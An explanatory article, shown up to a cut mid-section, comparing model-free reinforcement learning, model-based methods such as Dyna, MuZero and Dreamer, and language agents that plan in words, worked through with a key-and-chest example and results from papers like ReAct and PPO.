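# Planning in words compared with model-free and model-based reinforcement learning

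## What are the three ways of planning, and what is being compared?

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, usually many times in a row. An action may bring reward immediately or only through what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, has two established ways to account for both. A model-free agent learns from past reward which actions tend to turn out well, and repeats them. A model-based agent has a world model, which is anything that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. It uses this model to work out the consequences of its actions or to practise. Language agents, which are large language models that repeatedly read observations and produce actions, add a third way, which is to write out their intended steps in ordinary words before they act.

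The three are awkward to compare because their labels describe different kinds of things. "Model-free" describes how an agent learned, while a written plan is something an agent produces. But all three are ways of solving the same problem, so it helps to start there.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives the standard form, which includes a set of states and a set of actions. A state consists of whatever in the agent's situation affects what happens next. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor, γ, shrinks later rewards. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives an action (or probabilities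 over actions) for every state.

An episode is one complete run of the task. If its rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The agent tries to find a policy that makes this value as high as possible in every state.

A small example shows the difficulty. An agent in a start room can take a coin, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or pick up a key. If it picks up the key, it then walks down a passage and opens a chest, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Picking up the key and walking down the passage each give a reward of 0. Only the first step involves a choice. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the coin is worth 1 and the key is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The remaining return is 9 once the agent holds the key and 10 once it is in front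 of the chest.

So the key is by far the better choice, even though it gives no immediate reward. This depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the coin is better. The two options are equal when 10γ² = 1, which is at γ ≈ 0.32.

### Three routes to the key

A model-free agent starts without knowing what either action is worth, so it tries both over many episodes and keeps an estimate of the return that follows each. The estimate for the coin settles at 1. The estimate for the key stays near 0 until the agent first finds the chest by chance, then rises towards 8.1 as learning passes the chest's reward back to the earlier steps. From then on, the agent compares the two stored estimates and picks up the key because 8.1 is more than 1. Neither estimate includes any information about the chest itself, so if someone empties it overnight, the estimate for the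 key stays at 8.1 until the agent has made the trip again, perhaps several times, and found nothing.

A model-based agent can run its world model forward at the moment of choice. In the model, the coin gives 1 and ends the episode. The key gives 0, the passage gives 0, and the chest gives 10, discounted to 8.1. Each simulated sequence of actions and outcomes is called a rollout. The agent does not need to have walked the whole route, as long as its model has each step right. If it updates the model to show that the chest is empty, its next choice changes without another visit. A rollout of the key route that stops after two actions contains only zeros, so the agent takes the coin unless it adds a learned value for the point where the rollout stops.

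A language agent receives a description of the room and might write that the coin would end the episode, that the key probably fits the chest, and that it will therefore take the key, follow the passage and open the chest. It then acts with this plan in its context. The text need not include 8.1 or the discount factor. The model learned the connection between keys and chests from its training text, so the agent may succeed on its first attempt. That knowledge can also mislead the agent, because it could write an equally plausible plan in a room where the key opens nothing.

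*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) uses the classical definition of a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal conditions hold. "Key, passage, chest" is a plan for having the chest open, but "take the coin" is an equally valid plan for leaving with some money. A return ranks every outcome, whereas a goal condition only holds or fails, so a person who gives a language agent a goal in words has to choose one that favours the chest, with a return of 8.1, over the coin, with a return of 1. The plans in the paper consist of high-level steps, and the agent fills in the detail as it goes.

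### Two senses of "planning"

All three agents end up with the key. Whether all three planned depends on the definition, and the literature has several.

In the narrow sense, planning is computing with a model at decision time. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it roughly this way, as using an internal model to simulate future trajectories without carrying them out. By that standard, the agent with two stored numbers does not plan, and the language agent plans only if its writing involves some prediction of outcomes. In the broad sense, planning is any process that makes present choices reflect later consequences, so the agent with stored numbers does plan. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a case study on chess, uses the broad sense in its title, where "planning" refers to a network that holds the results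 of search.

The textbook definition falls in between. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that different fields use the word differently, and defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. Planning in this sense requires a model but can happen at any time, so an agent that rehearses with its model overnight and only looks up the resulting numbers in the morning has planned. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, which uses the model while the agent is choosing what to do, from background planning, which uses it to improve the agent away from the real environment.

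Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, argue against the narrow definition of planning, which requires explicit lookahead, because it describes a mechanism and leaves out its effect, foresight. A deep network that learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly would not count as planning under this definition, even though it would make almost all the same moves. They prefer to judge by behaviour, and look for an agent that copes with a huge variety of new situations, learns from relatively little data, and does better when it has more time to compute.

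These tests are much stricter than the broad sense of planning. The model-free agent in the start room makes a farsighted choice, but its two numbers don't help in a room with a different layout, and they wouldn't change if it waited another minute. But behavioural tests don't show which computation produced the behaviour. An agent could improve with thinking time for some reason other than weighing future actions, and the only way to find out is to look inside the network.

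In work on language models, "planning" can also mean planning the text itself. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from improvising and proposes two testable criteria. Roughly, the network must already encode a word that comes later in the text, and this encoding must influence the words it produces before that one. A model could plan the end of a sentence in this way without working out what happens when it takes the coin.

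Much of the argument over whether language models "can plan" comes from people using the word in these different senses. A sceptic may mean that the model doesn't search over predicted states, while an enthusiast points to behaviour that takes account of what comes later, and both can be right about the same system. "Lookahead" is a less ambiguous word for the narrow sense, which is judging an action before taking it by the states it would lead to.

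### Training, computation and text

For any of these agents, we can ask how it learned, what it computes when it acts, and what it writes down. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Take a language agent. Hanna and Corrado note that recent work has used model-free reinforcement learning to train language models to produce a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. As far as this stage of training goes, the agent is model-free. (The model learned to predict text beforehand, so the label covers only part of its history.)

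The way the agent was trained does not determine what it computes at decision time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that builds the model's prompts and calls its tools. The paper notes that one model can serve as policy, transition function or reward function, depending on the prompt. In the start room, the harness could prompt the model for the next action, for the result of picking up the key, and for how good that result is. If the harness chains these answers together, it uses the model as a simulator.

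Written reasoning also does not have to be simulation. Hanna and Corrado distinguish computation inside a policy from thinking that the policy selects as an action. Their "thought MDP" adds thought states and thought actions to the ordinary decision problem. A thought action changes the thought state, leaves the environment unchanged and earns no reward. This describes writing one more line of a plan fairly well. Their account contains no forward prediction or search. Thinking can help because it moves the agent to a better way of behaving that its policy already contained. For example, a language agent that has written that the key fits the chest may then act as agents do in stories about keys and chests, without having predicted anything.

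An agent may also compute a great deal without writing anything. Guez and colleagues built a network that learned by a model-free method but repeats its internal computation several times before each action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent of the same type for signs of planning.

| Agent | How it learned | What it computes when it acts | What it writes down |
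|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with stored values | Model-free, from reward | A comparison of stored numbers | Nothing |
| Agent that simulates at decision time | Learns a world model or receives one | Rollouts in the model | Nothing, unless someone logs the rollouts |
| Network of Guez and colleagues | Model-free, from reward | Repeated internal passes, open to interpretation | Nothing |
| Language agent | Text prediction, then often model-free reinforcement learning | Text generation, which may include simulated outcomes | Often a plan in words |

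### The five yardsticks

Planning horizon is the number of future steps whose consequences affect the present choice. An agent needs a horizon of three actions to choose the key for the right reason. The discount factor sets how much distant rewards should count. At 0.9, a reward twenty steps away keeps about 12 percent of its value, and at 0.99 it keeps about 82 percent. An agent's actual choices may not give distant rewards that much weight. The length of a written plan is a poor guide to how much they do, because an agent can list fifty steps without the fiftieth having affected its choice of the first.

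Latency is the time between an observation and the action chosen in response. The thought MDP can account for it by discounting steps of thinking. In their simplest setting, Hanna and Corrado discount a step of thinking as much as a step of acting. An agent in the start room could then think for nineteen steps and still get more from the key (1.09) than from taking the coin immediately, but a twentieth step would reduce the key's value to 0.98. If thinking is faster than acting, they suggest discounting it less. They also assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for a board game but, as they acknowledge, a problem for driving.

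Sample efficiency is how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a given performance. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes planning as trading computation for sample efficiency, so a sample-efficient agent may well do worse on latency. A language agent that opens the chest on its first visit has used a single episode, but it has also drawn on a vast body of text about keys, and a fair comparison has to report both.

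Interpretability is how well a person can tell, from what an agent exposes, why it acts as it does and what it will do next. The stored value of 8.1 is easy to read, but a person can learn very little from it about why the agent acts. A rollout lists the states the agent expects to pass through, at least where the world model uses states that a person can recognise. A plan in words is the easiest to read, but to make the agent interpretable it must also correspond to whatever produces the action.

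Finally, reliable control requires more than a high average return. Suppose one agent opens the chest in nine episodes out of ten, and in the tenth drops the key and gets nothing. Its average is 7.29, far above that of an agent that always takes the coin, but the coin-taker is more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering. Consistency means behaving the same way on repeated runs under the same conditions, robustness means degrading gracefully when conditions change, predictability means that the system can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety concerns how severe the consequences of failure are. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, which are roughly whether the agent can recover from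 an error and whether people can stay in charge of it.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also recommends measuring the whole course of a task and not only its result, since an agent can reach the chest after doing damage on the way. It warns that the ranking of agents can shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the runtime and the judge. An agent may therefore rank higher only because the tasks happen to suit it.

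## How does reinforcement learning plan, with and without a model?

An agent in the start room will prefer the key to the coin only if its estimate of the key's value reflects a reward three actions away. Model-free methods update the values of earlier actions to reflect that reward over repeated real episodes, while model-based methods calculate the key's value from what the agent has learned about each step.

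Many of these methods rest on Bellman's equation, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in this form for the value of an action:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)]

Q\*(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the possible next states. So an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In the start room, discounting reduces the chest's 10 to 9 at the passage and 8.1 at the key.

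### Q-learning

A Q-learning agent doesn't know R or the probabilities behind E. It keeps a table of guesses, and after each real action it moves one guess towards the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, using the reward and next state that actually followed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate, η, sets how far the guess moves. With η = 1 the new estimate simply replaces the old one. If every value starts at 0 and the agent updates each action as it takes it, the key route develops like this:

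| Successful trips so far | Pick up the key | Walk down the passage | Open the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first trip, the agent updates the key and the passage before it has seen the chest, so both stay at 0. On the second trip, it updates the passage using the chest's value, and on the third, it updates the key using the passage's value. Without simulating anything, the agent now has the same result in its table that a planner would have reached.

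The agent also has to make those three trips. Once it has tried the coin, its table holds 1 for the coin and 0 for the key, so if it always picks the higher value, it will take the coin forever. A common remedy is to act at random some of the time. If the agent picks at random in 10 percent of episodes, half of those picks fall on the key, so on average it makes one trip every twenty episodes and needs about sixty episodes to make three. If the chest is emptied, the agent wastes three trips learning this, one for each value in the table.

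A learning rate of 1 works here because nothing in the start room is random. If the chest held a reward only on some days, a rate of 1 would make each visit overwrite everything the agent had learned from earlier ones, while a smaller η would keep a running average. A smaller η also slows learning. At η = 0.5, the key's value is only 1.01 after the third trip, barely above the coin's.

A table doesn't work for a video game, because the agent rarely sees the same screen twice. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which beat human players at various Atari games in 2015, replaced the table with a neural network. Using a network makes learning less stable. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a "deadly triad" of ingredients that can make the estimates diverge: function approximation, updates towards the agent's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one it is learning. DQN combines all three.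 It limits the instability partly by storing past transitions in a replay buffer and sampling them at random, and partly by computing its targets with an older, frozen copy of the network.

The "max" in the update can make an agent overestimate an action's value. Suppose an action leads to a room with many levers, and each lever's reward varies widely but averages −0.1. After a few pulls, some lever will have a high estimate by luck, and the maximum picks out that estimate, so the agent overvalues the room. One fix is double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to pick the lever and another to evaluate it. An agent that maximises over a world model's predictions has the same problem, because it will tend to find the ones that are wrong in its favour.

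### Policy gradients and PPO

An agent can also adjust its policy directly. Suppose it picks the key with probability 0.5. Its average return is then 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.55. The key does better than this average by 3.55, and the coin does worse by the same amount. This difference is the action's advantage, Â. A policy gradient method runs the policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and changes the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction

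ĝ = average of ∇ log π(a | s) × Â

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the action. The gradient term points towards whatever parameter change would make the action more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy that way and a negative one moves it the other way.

Subtracting the average return makes a large practical difference. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the choice through a logistic function, so that at even odds the gradient term is +0.5 for the key and −0.5 for the coin. With raw returns, a key episode moves θ by 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.05, and a coin episode moves it by −0.5, towards the coin. These updates average to the correct value, 1.775, but an unlucky run of coin episodes would move θ the wrong way. With advantages, both kinds of episode move θ by exactly 1.775.

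The agent therefore needs an estimate of its average return from each state. Actor-critic methods learn this value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor). The critic also lets the agent learn from part of an episode. If a stretch of experience ends in front of the chest, the critic's value for that state replaces the rewards that would have followed, and the key's advantage is −4.55 + 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 3.55. But if the critic's value for that state is still 0, the advantage is −4.55 and the update makes the agent less likely to choose the key. An actor-critic agent that learns from short stretches therefore still has to wait for value to spread back to earlier states, much as a Q-learner does.

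PPO is a policy gradient method of this kind. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to get several updates from each batch of data, which with the plain method often changes the policy far too much. PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, through the ratio ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s), and maximises

average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

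where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. At ε = 0.2, an agent that started with a key probability of 0.5 gains nothing from key episodes once that probability reaches 0.6. It then collects fresh data, and the next batch can take it to about 0.72. The minimum keeps corrections at full strength, so if an update has made a good action less likely, the objective still rewards undoing the damage. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes, though it doesn't strictly forbid them.

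Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, worse than random, largely because it failed very badly on one task. The best variant that penalised policy changes instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

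A finished PPO agent in the start room would pick the key almost every time. Its critic would hold the 8.1, but it needs the critic only during training. All that remains when it acts is a tendency to pick up the key. (A large network may do more than this between input and output, a possibility that a later section takes up.)

### Computing values from a model

A model-based agent estimates from experience what each action leads to. After one coin episode and one trip to the chest, it has seen everything that can happen in the start room, so its model is complete.

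The agent can then apply Bellman's equation to every state in its model repeatedly, without going anywhere. The first sweep gives the chest a value of 10, the second gives the passage 9, and the third gives the key 8.1. The Q-learner learned the same values in the same order, but had to make two more trips to get them. If the agent sweeps backwards from the chest, it needs only one sweep.

An error in the model can lead the agent to make the wrong choice. Suppose the agent wrongly estimates that the passage opens only 10 percent of the time, and that the episode otherwise ends with no reward. The key is then worth 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.81, less than the coin's reward of 1, so the agent takes the coin. It has no reason to go near the passage again, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the model. Overestimates are easier to correct. If the model put the coin's reward at 20, the agent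 would take the coin, receive 1 and update the model.

The size of the error matters less than whether it changes the ranking. Any estimate above about 12 percent would still have ranked the key higher, so a model can be badly wrong about the passage and still lead to the right choice.

*Reinforcement Learning* describes a theoretical result on when this kind of learning works. The result treats training as a game in which one player chooses a policy that does well in the model, and the other fits the model to the data that the policy collects. When neither player can improve much, the policy is close to optimal in the real environment, within a bound that depends partly on how differently the best policy would perform in the model and in reality. The coin-taking agent has reached this point, because its model predicts the coin perfectly and no other policy scores better in that model. It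 still loses 7.1 in every episode. The bound allows for this loss, but the agent can't measure how differently the best policy would perform without trying the key.

### Dyna: imagined practice

Sweeping over every state is impossible in a large environment. Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, updates a few remembered situations at a time instead. After each real action, the simplest version does the following:

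1. It applies the Q-learning update to what just happened.
2. It records the outcome in its model.
3. It picks a state and action that it has tried before, looks up the outcome in the model, and applies the same Q-learning update as if it had just happened again.
4. It repeats step 3 a set number of times, then takes its next real action.

Suppose the agent has tried the coin once and has just opened the chest for the first time, with η = 1. Its model contains four transitions. For the value of 8.1 to reach the start, the agent has to draw the passage and later the key, which takes eight draws on average. With ten imagined updates per real step, it has about a three in four chance of valuing the key above the coin before the next episode begins.

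The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022) describes Dyna as treating a learned model as an environment for model-free learning. If the model is a table and the environment is deterministic, an imagined update in Dyna is the same as an update from a replay buffer, and *Reinforcement Learning* suggests that we can think of such a buffer as a kind of world model. So a Q-learning agent with replay, usually called model-free, can make the same updates as a Dyna agent, a standard example of model-based learning. Their updates differ when Dyna's model is a neural network, because a network can predict, sometimes wrongly, the outcome of an action the agent has never tried in that state.

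Errors build up as imagined sequences grow longer, so later methods keep the sequences short. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of MBPO, a 2019 method that starts each short rollout from a state the agent actually visited. Methods can also increase the share of real data as training goes on, so that the model's flaws don't limit the final policy.

### Model predictive control: plan, act once, replan

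Dyna uses its model to improve stored values, and the agent then acts on those. Model predictive control uses the model at the moment of choice. In state s, the agent looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total, or in symbols, leaving out the discount,

argmax over a₀ … a_d of E[R(s₀, a₀) + … + R(s_d, a_d) + V̂(s_{d+1})]

where V̂ is an estimate of what the final state is worth. It carries out only the first action, observes the state it actually ends up in, and plans again from there. Replanning limits the damage from a poor model, because the agent never follows an old prediction for more than one step.

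For a robot arm, each action is a set of continuous forces and there are infinitely many possible sequences, so the agent has to sample them. In random shooting, it tries many random sequences in the model and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method draws sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, fits a new distribution to the highest-scoring ones, and repeats the process with the new distribution.

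The agent evaluates each sequence of actions as if it would learn nothing along the way. *Reinforcement Learning* has an example in which this goes wrong. Going down always gives a reward of 20. Going up leads at random to one of two rooms. In one, going up again gives 30 and going down gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Both "up, up" and "up, down" average 15, so the agent goes down. But an agent that went up could see which room it was in and get 30 every time. Replanning doesn't help because the first action has already ruled out the better option. The method works best where outcomes are predictable and actions are continuous.

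### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search avoids this problem by considering what the agent would do in each state it might reach. An exhaustive tree is far too large for a game like Go, so Monte Carlo tree search grows one selectively. Each simulation has four phases:

1. **Selection.** The search starts from the current state and follows the most promising actions until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
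2. **Expansion.** It adds the new state to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** In the original form, it plays on from the new state, often at random, to see how things turn out.
4. **Backup.** It passes the result back up the path and updates the average value and visit count of every action along the way.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts reward in reinforcement learning, which permanently changes the policy during training, with reward in a search, which guides one decision without changing the policy.

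Most of the cleverness is in the selection phase, which has to balance actions that look good against actions it has hardly tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, use this rule, which picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) × (c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂))

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the total over all actions in that state. P(s, a) is a prior, a policy network's estimate of how good the action is, made before any search. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so the last bracket stays close to 1.25 until the search has made thousands of visits. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search tries the action and grows as it tries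 the others.

Suppose we apply the rule in the start room with a prior of 0.5 for both actions, the first tie going to the coin, and an untrained value estimate that gives 0 for every new state. The search finds that the coin is worth 1 and spends its first four simulations on it. By the fifth, the key's bonus is large enough for the search to try the key, but the search gets only as far as the passage, which the value estimate puts at 0. On the fifteenth, it tries the key again and reaches the unopened chest. On the thirtieth, it opens the chest and backs up 10, 9 and 8.1 along the path. This raises the key's average to 2.7, well above the coin's, and the search spends its simulations on the key from then on. An agent of this type acts on visit counts, so it doesn't favor the key until the 55th simulation, when the key has more visits than the coin.

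If a trained estimate valued the passage at 9, the search would find the 8.1 on the fifth simulation. A good prior would lead it to the key even sooner. So the search needs far fewer simulations when the agent has already learned roughly what it will find.

### MuZero: search in a learned model

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, ran this kind of search with the rules of the game supplied. It used a value network in place of random play in the evaluation phase. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, also learns its own replacement for the rules. It has three parts:

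- A representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value.

The search builds its tree out of hidden states. Each move in the tree requires one call to the dynamics function, and the prediction function supplies the prior and the value.

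MuZero's hidden states don't have to resemble anything in the game, because the model isn't trained to reproduce the screen. In training, the system takes a stretch of real play and unrolls the model for five steps, using the actions it took. At each step, the predicted reward should match the reward received, and the predicted policy should match the visit counts from the search. The predicted value should match the final result in a board game, or the rewards over the next several steps plus a search estimate of the rest in Atari. In the start room, the hidden states could leave out the colour of the walls as long as the model correctly predicted the 10 at the end of the passage. This is an efficient use of a network, but it makes the rollouts hard for a person to interpret.

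The third target creates a loop in which search improves on the policy, the policy learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better policy. To test how much this matters, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with the same network size and amount of training, but replaced the training objective with Q-learning and removed the search. This agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The researchers suspect that search gives a better training signal than Q-learning's noisy targets, though one game is weak evidence for a general claim.

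Search matters less after training, at least in some games. MuZero normally ran 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in board games. In Atari, it still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the policy network alone, and going beyond about 100 simulations brought no further improvement. In Go, longer searches kept helping, even at ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may be less accurate than the Go model, and that the policy had already learned much of what search could add.

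### Dreamer: a policy trained in imagination

The Dreamer agents do all their planning during training. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation. Its world model compresses each observation into a compact state and predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Unlike MuZero's model, it also learns to reconstruct the original observation, and Hafner and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on the training signal from this reconstruction.

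To train the policy, Dreamer starts from states it has really visited and lets its actor choose actions inside the world model for 16 steps. It then works backwards through the imagined sequence and estimates the return at each state as

R = r + γc[(1 − λ)v′ + λR′]

where r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, v′ is the critic's value for the next state and R′ is the return estimate from there. At λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and trusts the critic for the rest, as a Q-learner trusts its table. At λ = 1 it uses all the imagined rewards and turns to the critic only at the end of the sequence. Intermediate values mix the two. The actor then learns by a policy gradient, just like the agent with even odds in the start room, except that the episodes are imaginary.

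When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead" (Hafner et al.). The world model still processes incoming observations, but it doesn't simulate alternatives.

A natural extension of this design is to train the policy by differentiating through the world model, which means computing how a small change in an action would change the predicted reward. *World Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as a separate family of methods. *Physical AI* warns that this training should not change the world model's own parameters to raise the predicted reward. Otherwise, it could raise that reward by making the model predict a chest in every room.

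An agent can also learn by practising only inside a world model, without acting in the real environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on a fixed collection of Minecraft recordings. The world model first learned to predict video. The agent then learned to imitate the recorded actions and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning from recordings alone. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

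An agent trained only on fixed data can't check its model against the game during training, so it can't discover that a promising imagined route doesn't exist. *Physical AI* points out that a policy trained on fixed data may choose actions that the data don't cover. Dreamer 4's training penalizes moving away from the imitation policy, which should keep the agent closer to situations in the model's training data.

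### Where the border blurs

Many of these methods are not purely model-free or model-based. Dyna runs Q-learning on data generated by a learned model, and Dreamer runs a policy gradient on such data. *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (2026) describes a robotics system, DiWA, that runs PPO inside a learned world model. Even tree search, the method that plans most explicitly, relies on a learned value and a learned policy to keep the tree small.

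It is more informative to ask when an agent uses its model and what finally picks the action:

| Method | Where the model comes from | When the agent uses it | What picks the real action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No model | Never | The highest stored value |
| PPO | No model | Never | The policy |
| Dyna | Learned | Between real actions | The highest stored value |
| Model predictive control | Given or learned | Before every action | The start of the best sequence found |
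| AlphaZero | Given rules | Before every move, and to produce training targets | Visit counts from the search |
| MuZero | Learned | Before every action, and to produce training targets | Visit counts from the search |
| Dreamer | Learned | To train the policy | The policy |

When the chest is emptied, updating the model is enough to correct the behavior of an agent that searches all the way to the chest. A Dyna agent with the same updated model keeps picking up the key until enough imagined updates have carried the lower value back to the start. Dreamer's policy keeps picking it up until further training in imagination has changed the network. Even a tree search can get it wrong if it stops at the passage and the value network still assigns the passage a value of 9. An accurate model therefore does not guarantee that an agent will act on the information in it. That depends on how far the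 agent looks ahead with the model before relying on a value or policy it learned earlier.

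## How does a language-model agent plan in words?

A language agent chooses an action in two steps. It writes some text, and then picks an action with that text in front of it. If h is the history so far, z the new text and a the action, its policy is

π(z, a | h) = π(z | h) × π(a | h, z)

One network supplies both factors. Suppose that in 90 percent of episodes the agent in the start room writes that the key probably fits the chest, and then picks up the key 95 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent it writes about the coin's certain reward, and then picks up the key only 20 percent of the time. Its probability of picking up the key is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. Anything that changes what the agent tends to write will therefore change what it does, as long as its actions depend on the text. A later section examines whether they do.

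### From prompts to trained reasoning

The earliest methods, from 2022 and 2023, changed only the model's prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, and the model writes out its own reasoning in the same style. Researchers first used it for question answering, where the only action is to give an answer. An agent can also reason this way before every action, but the reasoning brings in no new information, so an invented fact in the first line can carry through to the end.

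In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) connected the reasoning to an environment. They expanded the agent's set of actions to include any piece of language. A thought changes only the agent's context, like the thought actions in Hanna and Corrado's account. An ordinary action goes to the environment, which returns an observation. In the start room, the agent writes that it needs the key and picks it up. It then reads that it now holds a key and that a passage lies ahead, and writes its next thought with that observation in its context.

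Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B between one and six worked examples per task. On questions that require several Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4 percent right, slightly below the 29.4 percent for chain of thought alone. It did better at checking factual claims, scoring 60.9 percent against 56.3 percent for chain of thought. When they read samples of the answers to the Wikipedia questions, they found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47 percent of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, against 16 percent for chain of thought. ReAct's gains were much larger in a text game about household tasks and in a simulated web shop, where it beat earlier agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 and 10 percentage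 points, respectively.

The thoughts may not have been responsible for the method's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested variations of the method in the household game and traced its success to how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Neither the interleaving of thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the results, and even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected performance.

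An agent can also write the whole plan first, "key, passage, chest", and then work through it. This keeps the agent working towards the goal, but an agent that never revises its list will try to open the chest even if the key has broken. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, let the agent revise its plan as it goes. A planner writes a list of steps, and an executor chooses each action using the list and the history. One model plays both roles. After every observation, the planner keeps the completed steps and may rewrite the rest. Model predictive control also replans after each action, but the language planner can rewrite its list without scoring any alternatives. Lu and colleagues argue that ReAct's thoughts focus too much on the immediate action, a criticism that the next section discusses.

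Revision can also happen between attempts. In self-reflective prompting, the model writes a note about why it failed, and the harness puts the note into the prompt for the next try. Once an agent has taken the coin, only this kind of revision can help, because taking the coin ends the episode.

After 2023, developers began to train the reasoning itself. They used reinforcement learning to teach models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to produce reasoning that ends in correct answers. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shift in agents. Earlier agents copied a pattern of thought and tool use from their prompts or from demonstrations. Newer agents still alternate between thought, action and observation, but they use results to learn when to call a tool and what to do if the call fails.

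In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested how well frontier language models plan. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including stacking blocks and delivering goods, and wrote the rules in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. The models had to write a complete plan without using tools, and a program checked every step. The two worked examples in each prompt came from other domains, so a close match between example and task can't explain the results.

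| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably outperforms GPT-4.1 because it was trained to reason. That seems likely, but the two models also differ in other ways, and nobody outside OpenAI can vary only the reasoning training to test its effect.

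### Why the agent finds the key, and when it doesn't

The language agent can choose the key on its first visit because it has already learned from text what keys and chests are for. As with the model-based agent's estimate of the passage, any confidence above about 12 percent is enough to rank the key above the coin.

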